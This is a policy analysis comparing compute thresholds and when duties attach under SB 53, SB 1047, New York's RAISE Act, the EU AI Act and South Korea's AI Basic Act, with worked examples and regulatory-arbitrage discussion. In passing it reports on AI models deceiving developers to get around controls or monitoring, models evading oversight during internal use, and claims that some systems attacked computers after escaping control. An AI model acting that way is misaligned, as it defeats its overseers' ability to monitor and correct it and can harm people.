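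The main weakness of single-run counting is that developers can stay below the threshold by splitting training into several runs. A company could train one model in three successive runs of 9.9, for a total of 29.7, without any run exceeding 10.0. A company can also lower its count without trying to avoid the rule. Suppose A finds that reinforcement learning gives better results for the same compute, so it cuts pre-training to 5.0 and raises reinforcement learning to 4.5. Its largest run falls from 7.0 to 5.0, but its total under SB 53 stays at 9.8.

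Single-run counting also needs a definition of a run. If a hardware failure stops A's pre-training halfway and A resumes from a saved copy, most engineers would call that one run. Whether it is still one run is less clear if A resumes three months later with new data on a different cluster. A cumulative count includes both halves in either case.

A different limitation of cumulative totals is that adding them across models can overstate how much compute a company used. Suppose A uses 7.3 to pre-train and fine-tune one model, then makes two versions of it with reinforcement learning, using 2.5 for a chat version and 3.5 for a coding version. The versions' totals are 9.8 and 10.8, which add up to 20.6, but A used only 13.3 because both totals include the first 7.3. Counting the shared training in both totals is reasonable for a law about models, since both versions benefit from it. A rule that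 limited a company's overall compute would have to count it only once.

Cumulative counting better suits a law concerned with what a finished model can do, such as the US export rule on model weights.

 

A drawback is that developers have to keep a running total across versions. A's total is 9.8, so any further training above 0.2 would cross the American threshold, and even a fairly routine update could turn its model into a frontier model. After that, minor updates do not each require a new transparency report. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a frontier developer to publish one when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

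## When obligations attach: planned compute, started training and completed training

Company A's total in the previous section was fixed because its training was over. During training, the total rises over weeks or months, and the developer usually has a planned final figure. A law can attach duties to that planned figure, to the start of a run that the developer expects to pass the threshold, or to the total actually passing it. The choice determines how much warning a regulator gets and what happens when training does not go to plan.

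### The moment each text chose

| Instrument and status | Earliest trigger | Due at that point | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Intention to develop a covered model | Report on planned training and security | Report red-teaming results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before initial training | Security measures, shutdown capability, safety protocol | Risk assessment before use or release |
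| SB 53 (in force) | Start of a run intended to pass 10^26 operations | Whistleblower rules; a risk framework for large developers | Transparency report at deployment |
| Amended RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | A disclosure statement and risk framework for large developers | Transparency report at deployment |
| Original RAISE Act (replaced March 2026) | Completed training | Nothing until deployment approaches | Safety protocol and safeguards before deployment |
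| EU AI Act (in force) | When the provider learns that training will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks |

The executive order had the earliest trigger because it required a company to report once it intended to develop a powerful model, but it did not explain what would prove intent. A signed contract for chips would be good evidence, much stronger than a line in a long-term strategy document. According to the Congressional Research Service, a later order, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, aims to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models without requiring licenses.

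Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, a developer had to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down and publish a redacted safety protocol "before beginning to initially train" it. The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before using it for anything other than training or evaluation. Companies that operated large computing clusters also had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model when the customer used enough compute to do so.

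The penalties for missing the first deadline were weak. The bill's largest fines, up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first violation, applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had started training without a protocol, the Attorney General's main remedy would have been to ask a court to order compliance.

New York moved its trigger from completed training to started training when it amended the RAISE Act. The amended law also requires a filing that California does not. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

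The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state does not have to approve the model. "Develop" presumably includes training, so a company with more than $500 million in revenue should file before its first large run, even though it only becomes a large frontier developer when that run begins. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very little compared with the cost of training at this scale.

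### The EU sequence

Under Article 52(1), in the wording on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, summarises the deadline in the same way. The guidelines turn this into a sequence of steps:

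1. Before the large pre-training run, the provider estimates the cumulative compute it will use, including synthetic data and later training.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most.
3. If the estimate is at or below 10^25, the provider monitors its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. It notifies the Commission if it learns that the total has passed the threshold or will pass it.
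4. The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached it, including any approximations.

The reason given in the Act's preamble for starting this early is that developers plan and reserve their compute before a large run.

Suppose a provider plans to use 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data, 7.0 × 10^24 on pre-training and 2.6 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Each stage is below the threshold by itself, but the planned total is 1.14 × 10^25. The provider should notify the Commission before pre-training and report 1.1 × 10^25. If it settles the plan on 1 March and starts pre-training on 1 June, the notification is due by 15 March.

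Rounding can hide whether a model very close to the threshold exceeds it. A provider that estimates 1.04 × 10^25 reports 1.0 × 10^25, the same figure as for a model exactly at the threshold, which the presumption does not cover. The Commission then needs the description of the method to understand why the provider notified it.

It is less clear how firm a plan has to be. The Act refers to the moment when it "becomes known" that the model will meet the condition, which suggests near certainty. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider is expected to notify when it can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". Suppose a provider intends to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP but thinks there is a 60 percent chance it will continue to 1.2 × 10^25. It should probably notify under the guidelines, but it could argue in court that the Act does not yet require this.

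### When the EU's risk duties begin

The duty to notify can arise well before the duties to assess and reduce risk. A provider must notify if it plans for its model to meet the condition for classification, but the model is not classified until it meets that condition. Under the guidelines, the risk duties apply from that moment.

In the example, the provider has used 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of pre-training. It passes 10^25 almost halfway through reinforcement learning, possibly months after it notified the Commission. Until then, the compute presumption imposes no risk duties on it.

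Another passage in the guidelines seems to imply an earlier date. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins at the start of the large pre-training run. The two passages are consistent if classification determines when the duties start and the lifecycle determines which stages they cover. Once the provider in the example passes 10^25, it must also consider risks from earlier stages, such as whether anyone could have stolen the weights it saved during pre-training. This will be hard to do well if the provider only starts its assessment then, so it has a practical reason to start earlier.

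The risk duties can also apply even when a provider has no duty to notify the Commission. A very efficiently trained model could have high-impact capabilities with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its provider would then have the risk duties, but under the guidelines only the compute thresholds currently trigger notification, so the Commission might not learn about the model until its release.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's risk duties still start from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold based on other criteria, the duties start when it informs the provider.

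### "Was trained" and "initiated the training of"

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough compute, but its definition of a frontier developer includes a developer that has only "initiated the training of" such a model.

Suppose a company is 3 × 10^25 operations into its first large training run, which it plans to take to 2 × 10^26. It has not yet trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading it has no frontier model. It is still a frontier developer, because the definition of "frontier developer" covers intended compute.

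It is less clear whether the unfinished model counts as a frontier model for the law's other rules. If it does, duties about "its frontier models" apply from the first day of training. Otherwise, the company is a frontier developer without a frontier model, and those duties don't apply until the run passes 10^26. The definition of catastrophic risk supports counting the unfinished model, because it includes risks from a frontier model's "development" as well as its use. The law's instruction to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes also supports this reading. The best argument against it is the wording "was trained".

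| SB 53 duty | Who has it | Can it apply before the run passes 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers and tell certain employees about their rights | All frontier developers | Yes, because these rules refer to foundation models |
| Avoid misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Probably |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Only if the unfinished model counts as a frontier model |
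| Publish and follow a risk framework | Large frontier developers | Probably, but its contents concern frontier models |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Only if the unfinished model counts and the company uses it internally |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Normally not, because it is due at deployment |

The answer matters most for incident reporting. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This could happen during training, and it counts even if no one is hurt. If it happens at 6 × 10^25 operations, the company must report it to the state within 15 days under the wider reading. Under the literal reading, the company has no duty to report it, although the law encourages reports about foundation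 models below the threshold.

SB 53 does not define the start of training. Developers often run small experiments before the main training run and may spend months generating synthetic data for it, but neither activity clearly "initiates" the training of the final model. The EU guidelines avoid part of this problem by distinguishing the large pre-training run from the smaller experimental runs before it.

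### A run stopped halfway

The next four cases test the American and European rules together, so they give compute as a percentage of the relevant threshold, which is 10^26 operations in the American texts and 10^25 FLOP in the EU.

Suppose a developer plans a training run that would use 160 percent of the compute threshold, but abandons it halfway, at 80 percent. The executive order would have required the developer to report its plan to the government before training. SB 1047 would have required it to prepare its security measures and safety protocol before training. The bill's later duties would not have applied, because no covered model existed.

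Under SB 53, the developer became a frontier developer when the run started. If it abandons the run and has no other frontier model, it seems to lose that status, because it has not used enough computing power and no longer "intends to use" it. If it pauses the run but means to resume, it still has that intention and keeps its status. The law does not address a company that has stopped and has not decided whether to resume. Such a company has an incentive to say it has abandoned its plans, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

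If the developer releases the 80 percent model, it does not need to publish a transparency report. New York's amended law gives the same results. Under the original RAISE Act, the developer would never have had any duties, because it had not finished training a frontier model.

In the EU, the developer should already have notified the Commission. Because the model never reaches the threshold, the compute presumption does not apply, and the risk duties do not begin unless the model has high-impact capabilities anyway. The guidelines have no procedure for withdrawing a notification that later events have made wrong. It would be sensible for the developer to tell the Commission that the run has ended and give the final total.

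### A run that exceeds its plan

A developer plans to stop at 90 percent of the threshold. The model is still improving, so the developer continues to 110 percent.

SB 1047 would have dealt with this case badly. The first set of duties was due before training, when the developer had no reason to think the bill covered its model. By the time the model passed the threshold, the developer would have missed the deadline. The bill allowed for a developer's reasonable assessment of cost, but not for a compute estimate that turned out to be wrong. A careful developer planning to use 90 percent of the threshold might have complied anyway, which would have extended the bill's reach in practice to models below the threshold.

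SB 53 causes fewer problems because its main duty for a new model, publishing a transparency report, is due at deployment. A developer becomes a frontier developer when it decides to exceed the threshold, or when it exceeds it without having planned to. In either case, it can still publish the report on time. A large developer with no earlier frontier model has less time to comply, since the law also requires it to have a risk framework and gives no grace period for writing one.

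If a developer mistakenly believes it has used 97 percent of the threshold but has really used 102 percent, it "has used" enough computing power and is a frontier developer without knowing it. SB 53 has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it covers only misleading statements about risk and compliance, so it does not excuse a missing transparency report.

The EU deadline depends on when the provider learns that it will pass the threshold. Suppose a run uses 10^23 FLOP a day, and the provider plans to stop on day 90, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. On day 80 it decides to continue to day 110. The provider must then notify the Commission by day 94, six days before the run passes 10^25 FLOP. If the provider does not notice until the run passes the threshold on day 100, the deadline is day 114, four days after the run ends.

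A provider that keeps poor records could therefore notify later than one that keeps good records. To address this, the guidelines call for providers below the threshold to monitor their compute closely. They do not specify how often a provider must update its forecast, which matters for a run of only a few weeks.

### A released model that passes the threshold later

Suppose a developer releases a model whose training compute is 95 percent of the threshold. Six months later, the developer trains it further with reinforcement learning, using compute equal to 10 percent of the threshold, which brings the total to 105 percent.

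In California and New York, the later training counts toward the 10^26 threshold. The developer probably becomes a frontier developer when it begins the reinforcement learning, because it then intends to exceed that threshold. It has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the updated version. The old version stays at 95 percent of the threshold and does not retroactively become a frontier model. If the developer keeps offering both, it must report critical safety incidents involving the new version but not the old one.

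In this case, the developer could not have met the duties that were due before initial training under SB 1047, because it would have finished that training long before it planned the extra stage.

Under the EU's "same model" rule, the updated version counts as a later stage of a model that is already on the market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the reinforcement learning will take the total past 10^25, so the Commission has some warning if the provider plans the training well in advance. The risk duties begin when the model passes the threshold, by which time customers are already using an earlier version. The provider can still hold back the updated weights until it has assessed them.

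Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this extension throughout such a model's lifecycle. A provider that released a model in July 2025 at 95 percent of the compute threshold and took it to 105 percent in late 2026 therefore seems to keep the later deadline, while a provider that trained a new model with the same total compute in late 2026 would have to comply at once. This gives providers a temporary incentive to build on old models and to describe new work as an update.

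### A model used only inside the company

A company trains a model with twice the threshold compute and never offers it to anyone else. Its engineers use the model to write software and do research.

SB 1047 would have covered this use directly by requiring a risk assessment beforehand. The company could not have used the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of starting this use.

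SB 53's transparency report requirement does not apply to a model kept inside the company, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. Giving outside experts access mainly to test the model does not count as deployment. The law does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether sharing the model with a sister company would count.

A large frontier developer's risk framework must still address internal use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It can specify the alternative schedule itself in California but needs the state office's agreement in New York. A smaller frontier developer does not have to send summaries, so California may never learn that its model exists unless a critical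 safety incident occurs.

The EU regulates models that a provider places on the market, which can include models used internally. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in France would probably meet this test, and one that runs an essential part of a delivery service might too.

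A model used only to help researchers design the company's next model probably falls outside the test. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the company never intends to place the model on the market, it seems to have nothing to notify, because the guidelines describe the notification duty for models in development as covering those trained "with a view to" being placed on the market. But if the company distils the model into a smaller one and sells that, the smaller one may count as a later stage of the original under the "same model" rule, and the systemic-risk duties could then apply.

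This gap is important for a law about systemic risk because an internal model can be a company's most capable one, and thieves can steal its weights whether or not the company sells access to it. The executive order would have covered such a model during development, since its reporting duties did not depend on release.

### Early and late triggers

The main argument for an early trigger is that some precautions are useful only if taken early. If a developer improves its security only after training, the weights may already have been stolen. A regulator that first hears about a model at its release has little time to test it or hire people who can. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that waiting for stronger evidence of risk could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible, if capabilities jumped suddenly. The committee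 was discussing whether to legislate at all, but the same reasoning favours telling regulators about large training runs before the runs finish.

The main argument for a late trigger is that records of chips, running times and model size can confirm a completed total, at least to within a margin of error. An intention can change quickly, and only the company knows it for certain. But plans do leave evidence. For example, a training configuration for 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens implies 1.2 × 10^26 operations by the formula C = 6PD, whatever the company says it intended. The European Commission can request such documents from providers. SB 53 itself gives California no equivalent power, so the Attorney General might obtain them only in a lawsuit.

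A trigger based on compute already used can still give a useful warning if the run is far above the threshold. At an even pace, a run passes the threshold after a fraction of its length equal to the threshold divided by the planned total:

t = L × (T ÷ C)

Here t is the time until the run passes the compute threshold T, L is the length of the run and C is the planned total compute. The table applies the formula to a 100-day run.

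| Planned total | Day the run passes the threshold | Days of training left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the threshold | 20 | 80 |
| 2 times the threshold | 50 | 50 |
| 1.25 times the threshold | 80 | 20 |
| 1.05 times the threshold | 95 | 5 |

An early trigger therefore adds the most warning for models just above the threshold. Developers' forecasts are also least certain for these models, so false alarms and missed notifications are most likely. Developers of the largest runs can be confident of passing the threshold, and notifying in advance is almost no burden for them.

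The EU combines the two kinds of trigger for notification, which seems the best of the arrangements compared here. A provider that is honest about its plans notifies early, and one that misjudges its compute or hides its plans still has to notify once it passes the threshold. But the Commission can detect a dishonest provider only if it has another source of information about the training. Governments would face the same problem with each other under a treaty that required advance declarations of large training runs.

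A mistaken early notification also does little harm, because the provider only has to send an estimate and an explanation. Under SB 1047, a mistake would have wasted more work, because the developer would have had to write a protocol and build a shutdown system before it could be sure that its model would be covered. Early triggers work best for duties that take little work and are easy to correct. Security measures are expensive, but an early trigger still suits them because they lose much of their value if they come late.

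### Notifications and enforcement since August 2026

The EU's notification duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Providers that were training or planning a model with systemic risk on the first date, and meant to place it on the market later, had two weeks from then to notify. According to the guidelines, the Commission will enforce against providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A provider that missed the 2025 deadline but notified before August 2026 therefore seems unlikely to face a fine for the delay.

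The most direct official account of what has happened since is the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short answer for companies. It states that since August 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has "received information" from providers and held technical compliance dialogues with them. It does not give the number of notifications or name any models. The information presumably includes notifications, since the answer mentions the duty to notify just before, but it could be mostly documents about risk management.

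The AI Office plans to keep using these dialogues as its preferred first step and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. It can then request information, evaluate models, require changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

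The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds it hard to predict how the AI Office will use these powers. Several European bodies, including the European Data Protection Board, have called for strong enforcement, while the AI Office emphasises dialogue. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine or formal designation for a missed notification. This is weak evidence that providers are complying, because the dialogues are not public and the formal powers are only four months old.

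American evidence will come later and cover different facts. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, without the developers' names. Companies do not have to tell California when they become frontier developers, so the summary will not show how many there are. New York's office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not how much compute they used or whether they filed before training began.

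## Different thresholds across jurisdictions and the room for regulatory arbitrage

A company that trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it worldwide has to notify the European Commission, assess the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. It has no duties for that model under the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. The tenfold gap between the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the states' threshold of 10^26 affects every model between the two, while differences in how the laws count compute matter only for models close to a threshold.

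### The models between the two thresholds

The research organisation Epoch AI lists publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list has 33 models, the newest from mid-2025, and 25 of them have a numerical estimate. Only two of those, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26. Another 21 are between the two thresholds. The last two, both from Inflection, are at exactly 10^25, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk only above that figure.

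| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
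| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |

The EU presumes that the first five models belong in its stricter class, but they fall below the American threshold. All five came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is not on the list, so the list can't be used to check commentators' frequent estimates that its training compute was below 10^26 FLOP.

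Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate and could be above or below 10^26. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but might be above it. Excluding the two Inflection models, the number above the EU threshold in mid-2025 was therefore probably between 31 and 53.

The individual figures are rough because many developers don't publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data. In those cases Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the test models, Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold. GPT-4.5 would be above the American threshold if its estimate were too low by a factor of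 only about 1.6.

The gap is wide in numbers of models but short in time for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth in the compute of the largest training runs at 4.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in about 18 months:

ln(10) ÷ ln(4.6) ≈ 1.5 years

So the EU threshold gives regulators roughly a year and a half of extra notice about the most advanced developers. The gap can last much longer for companies further behind. A company that trains every new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP will be subject to the EU's stricter duties indefinitely but will have no duties under the American state laws.

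### How many models SB 53 covers

Published figures for the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP range from one to several hundred. They differ mainly because they refer to different dates and because some are estimates for known models while others are projections.

| Date | Models above 10^26 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 (Grok-3) | Estimate for a known model |
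| Mid-2025 | 2, plus up to 8 with no estimate | Estimates for known models |
| By 2026 | About 10 | Projection from May 2025 |
| Start of 2027 | About 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80 | Projection from May 2025 |
| End of 2028 | 81 | Median of a separate 2025 forecast |
| By 2030 | 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528 | Projection from May 2025 |

All of these figures come from Epoch AI except the 2025 forecast of 81 models, which is reasonably close to the others. If Epoch AI's median grew at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028.

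The best available figure for December 2026 is therefore about 30 models. It is a projection made a year and a half ago, and there appears to be no published count to check it against. California does not keep a register of frontier models that could provide one.

Even if Epoch AI's projection of the number of models above 10^26 were exact, it would differ from the number that SB 53 covers. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built on it, are one entry. Under SB 53, a substantially modified version can need its own transparency report. The projection also leaves out models that their developers keep secret, some of which SB 53 covers, and it includes models from companies with no connection to California.

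The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and the two models estimated to be above the American threshold came from different developers. The number of developers may affect a regulator's workload more than the number of models, because one company can use the same risk framework for all its models.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree, and the decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP, the same as the American threshold. The Act does not list the stages of training that count, so whether a model close to the threshold is covered may depend on guidance from the Ministry of Science and ICT.

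A business responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Compute alone may not trigger these duties. In the version of the decree that the government published for comment in late 2025, the system also had to use the most advanced technology and pose a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Under that version, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations and still argue that the rule doesn't cover its system. That argument would not work under SB 53, because a foundation model above the threshold is a frontier model however safe it is.

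### Three ways to seek a lighter rule

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that lighter rules apply while its activity stays much the same. It is lawful, and a company can usually do it openly. It differs from evasion, in which a determined developer can sometimes get around a compute threshold in ways the law does not intend or permit.

The EU's rules cover companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are located, as Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* explains. Moving a training run from France to Texas therefore doesn't remove a company's duties if it sells the model in France. Keeping the model out of the EU does avoid the duties, but the company then gives up its European customers.

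A developer that withholds its model from the EU may also pass its duties to another company. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution and use, and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, that company counts as the model's provider. It may have difficulty carrying out the duties because it did not train the model.

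Withholding a model from the market achieves much less in California, because a company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 by training a model, or starting to train one, rather than by selling it. A developer based in San Francisco would still be covered even if it refused every customer in the state. New York's law applies only to models with some link to the state, so a developer with no operations there could avoid it by staying out of that market. South Korea's Act covers conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or Korean users, which is closer to the EU's approach.

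**Placing training or ownership in another entity.** A parent company might have a foreign subsidiary train its model. This makes little difference in the EU, where a provider includes anyone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name. The AI Office also oversees AI systems built by the provider of the underlying model or by another company in the same group, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

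Under the state laws, a subsidiary that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is itself a frontier developer, and its parent's revenue counts toward the $500 million test. If such a subsidiary earns $20 million a year and its parent earns $30 billion, the subsidiary is a large frontier developer and has all the heavier duties.

The rule on affiliates depends on control, so if a large company owns 20 percent of a developer and does not control it, the large company's revenue does not count. Selling a finished model to an unrelated buyer is another gap, because the buyer does not seem to become a frontier developer just by acquiring it. Both arrangements require the original company to give up control of the model, which is a large sacrifice to make just to avoid publishing a risk framework.

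A developer can stay below the revenue test by keeping its revenue at $500 million or less, but it then avoids only the heavier duties. A company that can spend nearly $140 million on one training run, the earlier estimate for 10^26 operations, is unlikely to turn away customers just to avoid writing and following a risk framework.

The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so fast-growing companies get some extra time without having to restructure. A developer whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until the start of 2028.

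EU and US state laws therefore leave developers different ways to avoid them. A company can end its EU duties by leaving the EU market, but not by moving its training. In California, where a company does business matters more than where its customers are. A developer that wants to avoid both sets of laws has to give up its EU sales and keep its development out of the US states that regulate it.

### What companies are known to have done

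The clearest documented case of withholding is Meta's July 2024 announcement that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and the dispute at the time was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training. The case shows that a large developer will leave the EU out of a release for legal reasons, but because it did not involve a compute threshold, it does not show that the 10^25 threshold would be reason enough.

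Other restrictions on access can be mistaken for arbitrage. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company said it did this to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Anthropic chose these partners by vetting them, and a limited release does not by itself take a model outside the AI Act's scope.

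The Commission has begun to use its powers over foreign companies. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. One set concerned safety and security. Mondaq reports that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined the informal compliance talks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and notes that a request does not establish a violation. A company that offers a model in the EU still has a duty to publish the summary, so failing to publish it is not arbitrage.

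There appears to be no public record of a company moving its training, transferring ownership of a model or limiting its revenue to escape a compute threshold. This is weak evidence that none has done so, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and companies don't have to explain their corporate structure to the public.

Another sign would be an unusual number of models just below a threshold. Epoch AI mentions a few slightly under 10^25 FLOP, such as the language model Yi Lightning and Meta's video model Movie Gen. But developers choose a model's size for many reasons, including the chips they have and the cost of running the model afterwards. Compute estimates are also typically off by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to show whether models cluster within 10 or 20 percent of a threshold. Regulators would need the developers' own figures to test this.

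### Who can change the threshold

The gap between the thresholds is not permanent, but changing the figure is much easier in some places than in others.

| Instrument | Who can change the compute threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by amending the presidential decree |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, which receives yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
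| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, which receives yearly recommendations from the state's AI office from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | The Under Secretary of Commerce can raise it, but only Congress can lower it |

An executive body can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature, especially if the threshold needs a small adjustment every year or two. But companies plan large training runs well in advance, and a threshold that can change quickly makes it harder for them to know which duties they will have. Legislators also lose some control over the scope of the law, though in the EU the Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months.

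Regulators who can update a threshold quickly may not do so. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, but the figure hasn't changed since the law entered into force more than two years ago. A fixed review schedule would make the decision harder to postpone. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular review periods, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of studies for the Commission.

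If the American states leave their thresholds unchanged, their laws will gradually cover more models. If Epoch AI's median projection is right, the number of models above 10^26 will grow nearly eightfold between the start of 2027 and 2030. This may not be a problem for California, because its law places only light duties on most frontier developers. In the EU, where the stricter class brings much heavier duties, the same kind of growth has already led to a dispute.

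### The dispute over the EU's 10^25 figure

In July 2025, before the duties applied, France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to contest their classification. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

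Epoch AI lists two models from the French company Mistral, the best-known European developer, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A modest increase in the threshold, to 3 × 10^25, would have excluded both from the presumption. Raising it to 10^26 would have excluded at least 21 of the 33 models on the list.

Some people who did not want less regulation also supported a change. The same month, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models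 would pass it within a few years.

They asked the Commission to use the tools it already had. It could raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The last option would be the quickest because it would not require changing the law. It would also give companies the least certainty, since a later Commission could enforce the rules differently.

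The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes keeping the present threshold and adding a third tier of general-purpose models, with a higher compute threshold and a presumption of "severe systemic risk". Developers in that tier would have to limit dangerous capabilities during training and keep hazardous model weights from spreading before release. The strictest rules would fall on a few companies, and the others would keep their present duties, but the change would need new legislation.

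In February 2026, press reports on an internal Commission document suggested that a decision was close. A delegated act that might revise the threshold was tentatively scheduled for 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The Commission put off further work on the qualitative criteria for systemic risk. That delay will be a problem if the compute threshold rises, because the Commission will depend more on other criteria to cover dangerous models below it, and companies will have more reason to ask what those criteria mean.

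By April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi. The amendments that took effect in July did not change the threshold. The most recent source, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, covers an 18 November meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states. The board discussed a review of technological developments, among other topics, but Uuk mentions no change to the threshold. It therefore still appears to be 10^25, with a few weeks left in the year in which the Commission had planned to consider revising it.

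Raising the threshold may have become politically harder. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026, as new models gained dangerous hacking abilities and some systems attacked European computers after escaping control. They want the Commission to enforce the existing rules fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. A government that asked to cover fewer companies now would have to answer these arguments.

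### How well compute tracks risk

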